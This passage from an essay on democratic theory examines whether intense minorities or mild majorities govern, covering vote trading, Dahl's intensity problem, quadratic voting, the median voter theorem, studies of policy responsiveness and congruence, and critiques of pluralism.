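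A shoemaker who values one option at 5 and the other at 4 casts the same ballot as one who values them at 5 and 2, so the ballot doesn't record how strong the preference is. Any procedure that collects one equal choice from each person loses this information, including preference training, in which developers adjust an AI model towards the answers that people rated higher in comparisons.

The totals also assume that one person's feelings can be compared with another's. Elections don't need this assumption, because each voter compares only his or her own feelings about different issues. Downs, as quoted by the study-guide site SuperSummary, says that a party has to know which issues matter most to each voter, but not whether shoemakers feel more strongly than clerks. Dahl doubted that anyone could compare feelings between people. If such comparisons are meaningless, so are the totals of 300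 and 360, and nobody can say whether the challenger's victory was good on balance. But most people do make rough comparisons of this kind, as when they let someone with a broken leg have the last seat on a train.

### Vote trading in a legislature

Downs's challenger puts together a bargain among voters who never meet. Legislators can bargain directly through vote trading, or logrolling, in which each side supports the other on the issue the other cares about more. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, checked several dictionaries and found that the political examples of "logrolling", from 1812 onwards, were all unfavourable, although the word carried no such disapproval when it meant neighbours helping each other to clear land.

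James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended vote trading in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). According to Miller's summary in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), they claim that votes have value like other goods, that trade in them is common, that it lets people express how much they care as well as what they want, and that it generally leads to a better outcome for society than voting without trade, though still not the best one. In their chapter on majority rule (published online by Econlib as *Simple Majority Voting*), Buchanan and Tullock argue that trading changes the result only when the minority on an issue cares sufficiently more about it than the majority does.

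In a hypothetical legislature, three members represent the districts of North, Coast and Hills, and each wants two local projects. A project is worth 5 to its own district and costs each of the other two districts 2, so it does more good than harm, but it loses by two votes to one if the members vote on each project separately. North and Coast can agree to support one of each other's projects, and each then gains 5 and loses 2. If Coast and Hills make the same deal, and so do North and Hills, all six projects pass. Each district gains 10 from its own projects and pays 8 for the other four, so each is better off by 2.

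If a project is worth only 3 to its own district instead of 5, it does more harm than good, since the other districts lose 4 in total. But North and Coast still want to trade, because each gains 3 and loses only 2. Hills loses 4 and has no say in the deal. When all three pairs have traded, each district has gained 6 from its own projects and lost 8 from the others, leaving it 2 worse off than if nobody had traded.

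Riker and Brams called this result the paradox of vote trading. A member can't escape it by refusing to trade, because if Hills refuses while North and Coast go ahead, Hills loses 4 instead of 2. The members could all gain by banning trades, but any pair would gain by breaking the ban.

The two versions of the example differ in how a project's gain compares with its total cost. Two members will trade votes when each project is worth more to its own district than it costs the trading partner, which here means more than 2. A project benefits the three districts as a whole only if it is worth more than 4. Members will therefore trade votes for projects worth between 2 and 4, even though these do harm overall. In a larger legislature, members outside the deal bear more of the cost, so this range can be much wider.

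Riker and Brams thought that occasional vote trading probably does good and that systematic trading can produce the paradox. They wanted partly to explain what E. E. Schattschneider had found in *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff* (1935), his study of how Congress wrote the American tariff of 1930. The law was supposed to favour a few deserving industries, but he judged that it protected industries so "indiscriminately" that it destroyed the point of the policy. A shoemaker gains little from higher shoe prices if leather, nails, hats and sugar also cost more.

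A stricter voting rule doesn't reliably prevent this. Uslaner and Davis, in a reply also called *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1975), showed that the paradox can occur even when every member has to agree. A unanimity rule lets each member block any bill, but a member may give up that power on one bill in return for something on another, and the losses from many such trades can exceed the gains.

Tullock also expected trading to solve the problem of circular majorities, in which every possible outcome loses to another. Miller reports that in the late 1960s and the 1970s about half a dozen scholars, working more or less independently, concluded the opposite, that circular majorities are nearly universal where logrolling is the norm. The three-member legislature suggests why. Some other majority would like to replace any bargain that a majority can strike. When North and Coast make a deal at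 Hills's expense, Hills has good reason to offer North better terms, and Coast can then outbid Hills.

Vote trading gives more influence to people who care more, as Buchanan and Tullock said, but it counts only the feelings of those who take part in a deal, which weakens the defence of it as a way of registering intensity. Downs's challenger likewise has no reason to care whether the losing 40% are mildly annoyed or ruined.

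### Dahl on strong minorities and mild majorities

In chapter 4 of *A Preface to Democratic Theory*, Dahl took up the moral question of whether strong feeling ought to count. He pictured opinion on a policy as a curve, with strong supporters at one end, strong opponents at the other and people who hardly mind in the middle. The height of the curve at each point is the number of citizens who feel that way.

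If the curve has a single peak in the middle, democracy works without much difficulty, because most people can accept the decision whichever side wins. It fails if there are two equal peaks at the extremes. Each half of the country then finds the other half's policy intolerable, so one half will be outraged under any voting rule. Wikisum's example is the American Civil War.

Dahl spent longer on the case where a large majority leans slightly one way and a smaller group feels strongly the other way. Majority rule then favors people who would barely notice if they lost. Admirers of the American Constitution often said it handled this case by letting a minority with strong feelings obstruct a majority with weak ones. Dahl tested this claim on the two institutions that seemed most likely to support it, equal representation of the states in the Senate and the courts' power to strike down laws.

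The Senate favours people in thinly populated states regardless of how strongly they feel, so it would not help the shoemakers if they lived in New York. It would also help a minority in small states block a national majority even when the minority hardly cared and the majority cared a great deal, which is the opposite of what the Senate's defenders wanted.

Courts have a similar weakness, because judges decide whether a law is constitutional without weighing how strongly each side feels about it. In 1918, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept the products of child labour out of interstate trade. The Court based its decision on the extent of Congress's powers, regardless of whether the mill owners or the public cared more.

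Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem of intensity. The people who write a constitution don't know who will care about what fifty years later. If they let any third of the legislature block a bill, a third that mildly dislikes the bill can block it as easily as a third that strongly opposes it.

The filibuster is a possible counterexample. For much of its history, this Senate practice let a minority block a bill by continuing to talk, which took time and stamina that a senator with mild views might not give. Southern senators used it in 1922 and 1938 to kill anti-lynching bills that the House of Representatives had passed. They plainly felt strongly, but Black Southerners had far more at stake. Most Black Southerners couldn't vote for a senator, so the filibuster reflected only the strength of feeling among people who already had power.

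The lynching bills also raise doubt about whether the intensity of a preference should count at all, because some people strongly want to control or hurt others. A defender of majority rule could reasonably argue that a white minority's wish to keep its Black neighbours in fear deserved no weight, however strongly its members felt it. Shoemakers who may lose their livelihoods have a better claim, but that judgement depends on what each group wants as well as how much it wants it.

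### Kendall and Carey's reply

Willmoore Kendall and George Carey, two conservative political theorists, thought that democratic theory had to take into account how strongly people hold their preferences. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey 1968) begins with two couples having coffee after dinner. They could play bridge, go to the cinema, listen to chamber music on the radio or sit and talk. Three of them have only a mild preference. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and strongly prefers not to play bridge.

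Kendall and Carey say that the group should do what Mr. Smith wants because this is "more fair", since the choice hardly matters to the others, and "more expedient", since it makes a quarrel less likely. The second reason doesn't depend on adding up different people's feelings. A group that repeatedly overrides its most determined members may break up, and a country that does so may face riots or secession, so even a majority that cares only about its own comfort has a reason to give way sometimes.

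The evening works out well because of conditions that a country lacks. The four friends can see that Mr. Smith is tired. They will meet again, so pretending would have consequences for him, and somebody else may have a headache next week. They need no rule for when to give way. Dahl could therefore agree that Mr. Smith should get his way that evening and still doubt that a constitution could secure the same result for a minority among millions of strangers.

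Carey (1972) takes the moral case further in *Majority Rule Revisited*. He imagines five shipwrecked men on a raft who must sail either north or south. One of them might know the shipping routes, or be much younger than the rest and have more life to lose, or bribe the others with hidden food. Carey removes these differences one at a time, until the five are equally informed and will benefit or suffer equally from the decision. He thinks majority rule is most justified in that case. Real policies affect people unequally, and he argues that the justification weakens as the inequality grows.

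The shoe tariff fits Carey's argument well because its stakes are very unequal. He asks those committed to majority rule to imagine a device on every television set that instantly registers the public's will. If they would refuse to be governed by it, he says, they must explain why, and he suspects their reason would be that policies affect people unequally.

Majoritarians can also answer that an equal vote protects people against officials who claim to know whose interests are greater. Carey compares politics to a proceeding in equity, where a judge weighs the circumstances of each case, but a country has no judge whom both the shoemakers and the shoe buyers would trust. One vote each is a crude measure of what people have at stake, but nobody can get more votes by exaggerating his stake.

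### Asking people how much they care

Exaggeration is the main practical obstacle to counting how strongly people feel. If a government asked citizens to rate their feelings about a tariff from 1 to 10 and added up the answers, anyone who wanted to win would answer 10. After one such vote, even honest people would learn that a truthful 3 gave them less influence than a 10.

An obvious way to test claims of strong feeling is to require people to give up time or money to make them. Someone who spends a weekend marching or gives a month's wages to a campaign has given more evidence of strong feeling than someone who ticks a box. But these sacrifices are harder for some people than for others. A retiree can attend a weekday hearing more easily than a nurse with two children, so attendance reflects free time as well as strength of feeling.

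Selling votes for money has the same defect in a purer form. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) recounts that economists and political scientists had long conjectured that a free market in votes would transfer influence to the people who cared most and compensate the others in cash. Critics objected that it would favour the rich and that the trades would harm third parties. A flat price is a further problem because, if the tenth vote costs no more than the first, anyone who thinks one vote is worth the price will want to buy as many as possible, and the most determined or richest buyers will outvote everybody else.

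Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with several colleagues in the 2010s, changes the price. A voter may buy any number of votes for or against a proposal, and the cost is the square of the number:

cost = v²

One vote costs $1, two cost $4, three cost $9 and ten cost $100. The organisers return the money to the voters in equal or nearly equal shares. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, a voter who cares twice as much has a reason to buy about twice as many votes and then stop.

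The calculation is short. Let u be the amount in dollars that a voter would gain if the proposal went the right way, and let p be the chance that one more vote decides the result. An additional vote is then worth p × u. Someone who already has v votes pays roughly 2v for a little more, so the voter stops buying where 2v = p × u, which gives

v = pu / 2

If everyone has the same estimate of p, each person buys votes in proportion to u. The side with more at stake in total therefore wins, and nobody gains by pretending to care more than they do, because the extra votes would cost them more than they are worth.

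In the shoe case, a shoemaker with $2,000 at stake buys 400 times as many votes as a household with $5 at stake. The 20,000 shoemakers together have the weight of eight million households. The ten million households that oppose the tariff outvote them, which is the right result if dollars are the measure, since they lose more in total than the shoemakers gain. (The calculation allows people to buy fractions of a vote.)

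Quadratic voting can also distinguish between the two versions of Downs's example, which an ordinary election can't do. Suppose voters decide each issue separately and the numbers stand for dollars. If the dissenters value the other groups' issues at $2, the majority has $120 at stake on each issue and the minority has $100, so the majority wins all three. If they value those issues at $1 instead, the majority has only $80 at stake on each, so the minorities win.

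The main objection is that the amount people would pay depends on their wealth as well as how strongly they feel. If a rich landlord would pay $10,000 to stop a law and a poor tenant who cares just as much about passing it would pay $100, the landlord buys a hundred times as many votes. Squaring the cost keeps a rich voter from buying votes without limit, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

Defenders of quadratic voting reply that everyone could be given the same number of credits to spend across many issues, instead of money. In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version of this method to rank bills competing for funds. Equal credits remove the advantage of wealth, but also the comparison between people that made the dollar version attractive, because someone who cares little about politics gets as many credits as someone whose livelihood depends on it.

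In the version of Downs's example where the challenger's victory did good, if every voter gets 100 credits to divide among the three issues, a shoemaker who values the tariff at 5 and the other issues at 1 each will buy about 9.6 votes for the tariff. Each of the 40 voters who value every issue at 1 will buy about 5.8 votes against it, and each fisher and farmer will buy about 1.9 against it. For every 100 voters, the tariff loses by roughly 308 votes to 192. The fuel and water subsidies lose by the same margin, even though the minority had more at stake on each issue.

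Organised groups could also manipulate either version. One shoemaker who wants ten votes pays $100, but ten shoemakers who buy one vote each pay $10 in total. An association can therefore gain votes cheaply by persuading each member to buy a few more than they would alone. Ten million scattered households have no association to coordinate them in this way.

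## The case that majorities govern after all

The shoe-buying households have no association to coordinate them, but on the majoritarian view they don't need one. A party that wants to win can't stray far from what most voters want. Voters can also remove a government whose results they dislike, even if they never read its programme. They may let the shoemakers keep their tariff because five dollars a year is too little to fight over, though five hundred would be enough.

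Majoritarians can accept most of Dahl's description of lobbying and bargaining. He agreed that a consensus among politically active people limits what groups can get. Majoritarians think this consensus settles the important questions by setting those limits, and groups bargain over what is left.

### The median voter result

Suppose five voters want a shoe tariff of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent, and each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own figure. The median voter, the one in the middle, wants 5 percent. The voters at 0, 2 and 5 prefer that to any higher tariff, and the voters at 5, 10 and 20 prefer it to any lower one, so 5 percent beats every other proposal in a two-way vote. The economist Duncan Black proved the general version in 1948, and Downs applied it to parties. A candidate who proposes 10 percent loses to a rival who proposes 5, so two candidates who care only about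 winning should both propose 5 percent.

The median voter gets this outcome without organising, and strong feelings don't change it. If the voter who wanted 20 percent came to want 60, however strongly, the median would still be 5. Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, points out that on a question with only two answers, such as whether to have the death penalty, the median citizen's choice is the majority's choice. The result then predicts that the majority will always win.

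The proof needs several assumptions, and real elections breach most of them.

- The options lie on a single line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. When an election bundles many issues together, a coalition of minorities can beat the programme that takes the majority side on each.
- There are two candidates. If two have met in the middle, a third can stand just to one side of them and take nearly half the vote.
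- Everyone votes. If people with strong views vote more often, the median of those who turn out will differ from the median of the population.
- Candidates know what voters want, care only about winning, and can be trusted to keep their promises. Many politicians have views of their own, and in the United States they usually have to win a party primary first, where the median voter is further from the centre.
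- A slightly closer position is enough to win a voter's support for certain. In practice, few people would change their vote over one percentage point on a tariff.

The prediction can still be useful when one of its assumptions fails. For instance, if most issues divide voters along roughly the same left–right line, parties will still have a reason to stay near the middle of it, though the theorem can't establish how near.

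### Removal and tolerated concessions

Voters can threaten to remove a government without comparing programmes. They only have to notice that schools or wages have got worse and vote against whoever was in charge. A government that expects this will try to avoid it, so if the threat works, few governments may fall.

This threat is weak, however, because few households will base their one vote on five dollars. Majoritarians answer that this is the majority's own choice, and that it still has the power to abolish the tariff even if it doesn't bother to.

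That answer is weaker when concessions add up. Two hundred measures that each cost a household five dollars a year cost it a thousand dollars together, though no single measure is worth changing a vote over. A party could campaign against the total, but each measure would have its own defenders. The argument is also hard to test unless its supporters say in advance which issues matter to the majority. Otherwise they can describe every defeat as something the majority chose to tolerate.

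### Evidence that policy follows opinion

The most favourable evidence for majoritarians comes from research on responsiveness, the tendency of policy to move in the same direction as public opinion. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared changes in Americans' preferences with changes in policy between 1935 and 1979. The two matched to a considerable degree, especially for large, lasting changes in opinion on salient issues. (Page and Shapiro called this match "congruence", a term later researchers mostly reserve for agreement between policy and the majority at one moment.) They concluded that opinion was often a proximate cause of policy, and that it affected policy more than policy affected opinion.

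They also warned against concluding that responsiveness pervades American politics. One reason is that researchers can measure a change in opinion only where pollsters have asked the same question twice. Pollsters repeat questions about wars and civil rights but seldom ask about imported shoes. The issues with the best data are therefore likely to be those on which the public is paying attention and small groups have the least freedom.

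In *Dynamic Representation*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson (1995) studied national policy as a whole. They treated public opinion as a single preference, often called the public mood, which moves in a liberal or conservative direction. They built several measures of policy for the House of Representatives, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court, and concluded that policy follows the mood.

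They proposed two ways this could happen. Elections can replace liberals with conservatives, or the reverse, and the new officials make different policy. Or officials already in office can work out what current opinion will mean for their future and adjust before anyone votes. The second way depends on the threat of removal, so it should matter less for Supreme Court justices, who never face an election.

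A measure this broad is weak evidence of who wins a particular dispute. If Congress raises spending on schools and health after public opinion turns liberal but leaves an unpopular gun law alone, overall policy has still moved in the same direction as opinion. Dahl's claim was about particular policies, so the finding is consistent with much of it.

### The public as a thermostat

For majorities to keep governments in line, they have to notice what governments do. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested whether they do so by studying opinion about federal spending. He compared the public to a thermostat, which signals for more heat when a room is too cold and stops once the room is warm enough. His model is

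ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Here P* is the level of spending the public would like, P is the actual level, and R is P* minus P, or how much more spending the public wants. Δ means the change from one year to the next. Suppose the public would like $100 billion for defence and the government spends $90 billion, so R is 10. If the government then raises spending to $105 billion, R falls to −5, and the public now wants less spending even though its preferred level hasn't changed.

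Surveys ask people whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount. They do not ask for an ideal defence budget, and Wlezien thought it would border on the absurd to suppose that people have one. For defence and five social programmes (cities, education, the environment, health and welfare), he subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little", then compared yearly changes in the result with the money that Congress had appropriated. To allow for changes in how much defence people wanted, he used survey answers about how much they disliked the Soviet Union.

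When appropriations rose, the public's wish for more spending fell, and when appropriations fell, it rose. This held for defence and across the set of social programmes. Wlezien had budget data for the social programmes only from 1977 to 1991, a short period for a statistical test. But the introduction to the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left* (2022) describes later work by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka with the same result. They found that newspapers and television give a good indication of which way national policy is heading, and that the whole public reacts, including people who follow politics less closely.

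The thermostatic model doesn't fit every issue. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner apply it to issues that divide the parties, but use a different model for issues of cultural change, where opinion moves in one direction for a long time as society's values shift.

Wlezien's result also supports only half of the majoritarian case. His test shows that the public reacts to Congress, but majoritarians also need evidence that Congress reacts to the public, such as Page and Shapiro's. Another of his findings does help them. Depending on the programme and the year, between 25 and 50 percent of respondents thought spending was about right, and the median voter was often among them. The overall size of these budgets was therefore often close enough to what the median voter wanted, though that voter might still have objected to how the government spent the money.

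### How often the majority gets its policy

A more direct test of who wins is congruence, meaning whether the policy in force matches the view of most citizens. Lax and Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support in each American state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They found policy highly responsive to opinion on the particular issue, even after controlling for other influences. Yet policy agreed with the majority only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

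Others have found slightly better figures. Matsusaka examined ten prominent issues in all fifty states and found that policy agreed with the majority in 59 percent of the 500 cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An earlier draft, *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy*, reports that agreement was roughly 17 to 19 percent higher in states with the initiative, which lets citizens propose a law and vote on it. One would expect this from the median voter result, because an initiative lets citizens vote on one issue separately from the others. But Lax and Phillips found no such effect.

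Errors in measuring opinion could explain some of the gap. If 52 percent of a state supports a policy but a survey estimates 49 percent, a researcher will wrongly record a government that adopted the policy as having defied the majority. Such errors pull measured congruence towards 50 percent.

Matsusaka (2025), in *The Journal of Politics*, measured opinion in each district with referendum results rather than surveys. The article uses laws that citizens had forced to a referendum after the legislature passed them, so voters and their legislator had voted on the same law. A 2024 draft by Matsusaka describes the data as 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws in nine states. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time.

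The 66 percent figure is for legislators' votes, and the 50 percent figure is for policies. A legislature whose members mostly vote with their districts can still leave an unpopular law in force, for example because a committee blocks a vote on repeal. The laws in the referendum study were also unusual, since each had angered enough people to fill a petition. Even so, the study makes it hard to blame the whole shortfall on bad polling.

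### Why a candidate would side with the smaller group

In Downs's account, a challenger needed several minorities to beat a majority. Hill (2022) argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that one minority can be enough, because candidates are more certain of winning the votes of people who care intensely about an issue.

In a hypothetical electorate of 100 voters, 90 mildly favour background checks on people who buy guns and 10 strongly oppose them. A candidate who opposes the checks becomes 1 percentage point less likely to win the vote of each supporter of the checks and 15 points more likely to win the vote of each opponent. The candidate can expect to lose 0.9 votes (90 × 0.01) and gain 1.5 (10 × 0.15). The other candidate has the same incentive, so both may oppose a measure that 90 percent of voters want. Because the majority is nine times as large as the minority, the minority wins if its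 members' votes are more than nine times as sensitive to the issue.

Hill's chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition* drops the assumption that a slightly better position is sure to win a vote, but keeps the assumption that politicians want to win. Hill chose its six assumptions to exclude the existing explanations for defeated majorities, because he wanted to show that intensity and electoral competition could produce such defeats on their own. If he is right, making elections more competitive won't always help the majority, and could hurt it.

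Candidates also have to find out which voters care strongly about an issue. In Hill's account, these voters reveal themselves by volunteering, giving money and speaking out. He argues that a politician who sides with them may be representing the constituency well, since a defeated majority may have had little at stake. Majoritarians can accept his model and still object to that conclusion, because these efforts depend on free time and money as well as on how much voters care.

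### Senators' votes as re-election nears

The Senate offers a good test of this idea because its members serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so in any vote some senators are close to an election and others are years away from one. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to study votes on guns, the environment and abortion. Few Americans put these issues first. In Gallup surveys from 2017, less than 3 percent of respondents named the environment as the country's most important problem, less than 2 percent named gun control, and less than half a percent named abortion.

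Each issue has a different balance of committed voters. Bouton and colleagues judged that gun-rights supporters were much stronger than committed supporters of gun control, and that environmentalists had no organised single-issue opponents. On abortion, both sides had committed groups of similar size. They therefore predicted that Democrats would move towards gun rights as re-election approached, that Republicans would move towards environmental protection, and that neither party would move on abortion.

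They took lists of relevant votes from campaign groups and compared senators in the last two years of their terms with senators who had more time left. They also compared each senator with his or her own earlier record, in case the Senate scheduled gun votes when certain members were up for re-election.

| Issue | Period | Senators' votes | Change near re-election | Comparing different senators | Comparing the same senator over time |
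| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns | 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats more pro-gun | 7.0 to 8.5 points | about 10 points |
| Environment | 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans more pro-environment | 1.7 to 2.2 points | 1.3 to 1.4 points |
| Abortion and reproductive rights | 1997–2012 | 4,995 | Neither party | No significant change | No significant change |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, cast eleven votes on gun bills in the period. He voted pro-gun once, in 2008, and that was the only one of the eleven votes he cast within two years of running for reelection.

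Money probably doesn't explain the changes, since lobbying spending on gun regulation was about 2 percent of what finance or health interests spent. The changes also appeared mainly among senators who had something to lose. Bouton and colleagues found no significant change among those who were retiring or had won by margins in the top tenth. Democrats moved towards gun rights only in states with a moderate number of subscriptions to gun magazines. The researchers expected this, since a senator can ignore a tiny group and will defer to a very large one throughout the term.

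The evidence from retiring senators is weaker than it sounds because the estimates are imprecise. In one of the seven versions of the analysis, retiring Democrats moved about 9 points towards gun rights, slightly more than Democrats seeking re-election did, though the change was not statistically significant at the usual level. The environmental effect is also small. Republicans were about 38 points less likely than Democrats to vote for environmental protection, so a change of 2 points closes about a twentieth of the gap. The change on guns is larger, at about a sixth to a quarter of a 42-point gap.

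A majoritarian could say that these senators were just moving towards their state's median voter. A Democrat is probably to the left of that voter and a Republican to the right, so both have reason to move towards the middle before an election. This is quite plausible on the environment. In a 2017 Gallup poll, only 35 percent of people wanted to put economic growth ahead of the environment, so a Republican who turned greener may have been joining a majority. But a general move to the middle should also have appeared on abortion, and it didn't, which is the best reason to think that committed groups, not the median voter, moved the senators on guns.

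Bouton and colleagues open with a defeat for gun control. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed twenty children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate failed to pass wider background checks, even though polls showed 90 percent support for them. The opponents' passion was only part of the reason. Most senators sided with the public, voting 54 to 46 for the amendment, but it needed 60 votes to pass.

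The 90 percent figure may also overstate support for extending background checks. In 2016, Nevada voters narrowly approved a measure to extend them, and Maine voters narrowly rejected one. Bouton and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and argue that ballot measures have their own bias, because single-issue voters are more willing to pay for petitions and to turn out, and because the wording of a measure can affect the result.

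### Following opinion and missing the majority

Lax and Phillips found high responsiveness and low congruence in the same data, and the two are compatible. Suppose that 52, 55, 58, 62, 68 and 75 percent of people in six states support a policy, and that only the last three states have it. Policy is responsive because the states with more support are the ones that have it. But congruence is low because a majority supports the policy in all six states and only half of them have it.

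In this example, a policy needs about 60 percent support to pass, while majority rule would require just over 50. An intense minority, a governor's veto or a rule like the Senate's could raise the threshold. A researcher who studied only responsiveness might miss this, because policy would still follow opinion from state to state. The same can happen over time. If the public's ideal school budget rises from $100 billion to $110 billion while the actual budget rises from $60 billion to $70 billion, the government has matched the change in opinion exactly but still spends $40 billion less than the public wants.

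Congruence can also be high without any measured responsiveness. If support for a policy ranges from 60 to 90 percent across states and every state has the policy, the majority wins everywhere, but differences in support don't predict any difference in policy.

Matsusaka (2025) examines the standard statistics for measuring representation. Researchers fit a line that relates what legislators do to what citizens want, and call its slope, β, "responsiveness". If legislators ignored citizens altogether, β would be zero, so a positive β is a sign of at least some representation, but it doesn't show how much. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), he warns that a higher β needn't mean better representation, although researchers often use β to compare parties, periods, or states with and without direct democracy.

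Recent work on the states suggests that something like a supermajority requirement exists in practice. *Democratic Deficit on Salient Issues*, a follow-up to Lax and Phillips with newer data, finds that the gap between state policy and majority opinion persists, with some improvement on seven prominent questions of health care and immigration. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was lopsided, whereas under simple majority rule a majority of 55 percent would have the same effect as one of 75 percent.

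### What would refute each side

Dahl's claim would fail if the majority usually won on issues where it cared mildly and an active minority opposed it. Researchers would have to show that policy on these issues matched majority opinion, and also that it changed when the majority changed its mind and the organised groups did not. The findings on congruence fall far short of refuting him. The findings on responsiveness don't refute him either, since he accepted that broad opinion limits what groups can win.

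A congruence rate of 50 or 59 percent refutes the simplest majoritarian claim, that policy matches majority opinion on each issue. The more careful claim, that the majority controls what matters to it, would be false if policy went against the majority through several elections on a question most voters considered important, and the governments responsible didn't lose votes over it. A majority's defeat on guns doesn't refute this claim, because so few people consider guns the most important issue.

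Hardly any single issue would meet the majoritarians' condition if "important" meant "most important". In the 2017 Gallup surveys, about 10 percent of respondents put health first and about 8 percent immigration. More than 20 percent chose poor leadership or dissatisfaction with government, which isn't a policy. Majoritarians therefore need a looser standard of importance, set before they look at who won. Health care and immigration would probably meet any reasonable standard, so the fact that a deficit persists in the states, even with some improvement on those issues, is evidence against the majoritarians.

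## The case that the same few minorities govern

If policy often departs from majority opinion, that would fit Dahl's view that many minorities govern, but it would fit equally well if a few well-organised groups won nearly everything. Pluralism therefore also requires that a group which loses on one issue, such as tariffs, has a fair chance of winning on another, such as schools. From about 1960, critics argued that pluralists had mistaken a contest among a few groups for one that anybody could enter.

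### Who gets organised

E. E. Schattschneider, who had studied the tariff of 1930, returned to pressure groups in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) and asked how much of the country they represented. He set aside groups that hoped to benefit everyone, such as opponents of the death penalty, and looked at organisations that wanted something for their own members. Roughly two thirds of the organisations in an index of lobbyists from the late 1940s represented business. Surveys also showed that people with more money and education were more likely to belong to an organisation. Schattschneider wrote that in the pluralists' heaven the "heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". MDWiki's entry *Elmer Eric Schattschneider* quotes his verdict that the system is "skewed, loaded and unbalanced in favor of a fraction of a minority".

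He also denied that the strength of the groups in a dispute decides the outcome, because bystanders can join in. His opening example was a fight between a Black soldier and a white policeman in a Harlem hotel in August 1943. News of it spread, crowds gathered and a riot followed, and by then it hardly mattered which of the two men was stronger. The audience is nearly always bigger than the groups that start a dispute, so the losing side has a reason to draw more people in and the winning side has a reason to keep them out. In the shoe case, the shoemakers do best if a subcommittee sets the tariff while few people are paying attention. Importers who lose there might try to make the price of shoes an election issue.

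According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider. 1960. The semisovereign people*, Schattschneider faulted group theorists for assuming that government merely ratifies the existing balance of power among groups. He thought groups often turn to government to upset that balance. This gives weak groups a way to win, but only if they can get the public's attention, and the public can attend to only a few disputes at once. SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions*, a class handout, includes his remark that "organization is the mobilization of bias". He meant that any way of organising politics makes some conflicts easy to fight and others hard. If two parties divide the voters by religion, for instance, debtors of both faiths will struggle to make debt an issue. Schattschneider put his hopes in political parties, which need a majority and so have a reason to seek out people whom no pressure group represents.

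The Italian political theorist Giovanni Sartori defended Dahl and others against such critics. In *Anti-Elitism Revisited* (1978), he complained that the line about the upper-class accent could only help to downgrade democracy into "a system of social envy". He was objecting to the effect of the line, which may still be true. A better objection is that Schattschneider counted groups, not victories. Shoemakers and shoe importers both count as business in his index, but when they fight over the tariff, one of them loses.

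The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why so many people have no group at all. A household that campaigns against the shoe tariff bears the whole cost of its effort, makes almost no difference to the result, and will pay less for shoes if other households succeed without it. Since every household can reason this way, perhaps none will act, even though all would gain. Olson concluded that a large group will organise only if it can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. A small group has less difficulty, because one member may gain enough to pay for the campaign alone. By this reasoning, twenty thousand shoemakers would also have trouble organising, but the owners of five shoe factories would not. Olson's argument contradicts Truman's expectation that people with a shared interest will organise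 when something threatens it.

### Issues that nobody raises

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz responded to *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl's study of who prevailed in particular decisions in New Haven. They agreed with pluralists that a reputation for power doesn't prove that someone has it, but argued that groups can also win by keeping a question from coming up. Stone (2006), in *Peter Bachrach and Morton S. Baratz. 1962. "Two Faces of Power"*, describes their article as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist.

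1. One group has power over another when it prevails in a decision that affects them both.
2. It also has power when it strengthens values, customs or procedures that confine public debate to questions that can't hurt it much.
3. A researcher who studies only the decisions that a government made will miss this second kind of power.
4. Choosing the most hotly disputed decisions doesn't help, because the most threatening questions may never have reached the point of dispute.

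Bachrach and Baratz gave the example of a professor who is unhappy with a long-standing university policy. Alone in his office, he resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but at the meeting he says nothing. He may fear that his colleagues will think him disloyal, or expect no support. A researcher who read the minutes would find no disagreement and might conclude that the professors were content.

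Other people can check the results of Dahl's method. SLCC Pressbooks, an open textbook, makes this point and adds that the method's focus on observable outcomes leads researchers to overlook subtler kinds of power. But countless things never happen in any town, mostly because nobody wants them, so someone who claims that a powerful group suppressed an issue has to show that people had a grievance, and that something the group did, or that they expected it to do, kept them quiet. Bachrach and Baratz later accepted part of this, writing in *Power and Poverty* (1970) that where a researcher finds no conflict, open or hidden, the presumption must be that people agree.

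Comparing similar places can make a suppressed issue easier to detect. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on U.S. Steel, did not do so until 1962. Crenson thought that the company's reputation for power had delayed the issue in Gary, although the company had said and done little about it. The evidence is suggestive, since two towns can differ in many ways besides who owns the steelworks, but the study does show that researchers can investigate why an issue failed to come up.

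### What business gets without asking

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Dahl's co-author Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in every market democracy, whatever its lobbyists do. The political scientist John Manley, who wanted to replace pluralism with a Marxist analysis of class, set out this argument and criticised its conclusions in *Neo-Pluralism* (1983). In his account, business and government direct the economy together, with business as the senior partner. Companies decide how many people to hire, what to make and where to build, and these decisions affect the public as much as most laws do. A government in a market economy can't simply order companies to invest, so it has to induce them. Officials whose jobs depend on prosperity will therefore try to find out what companies need before anyone lobbies them.

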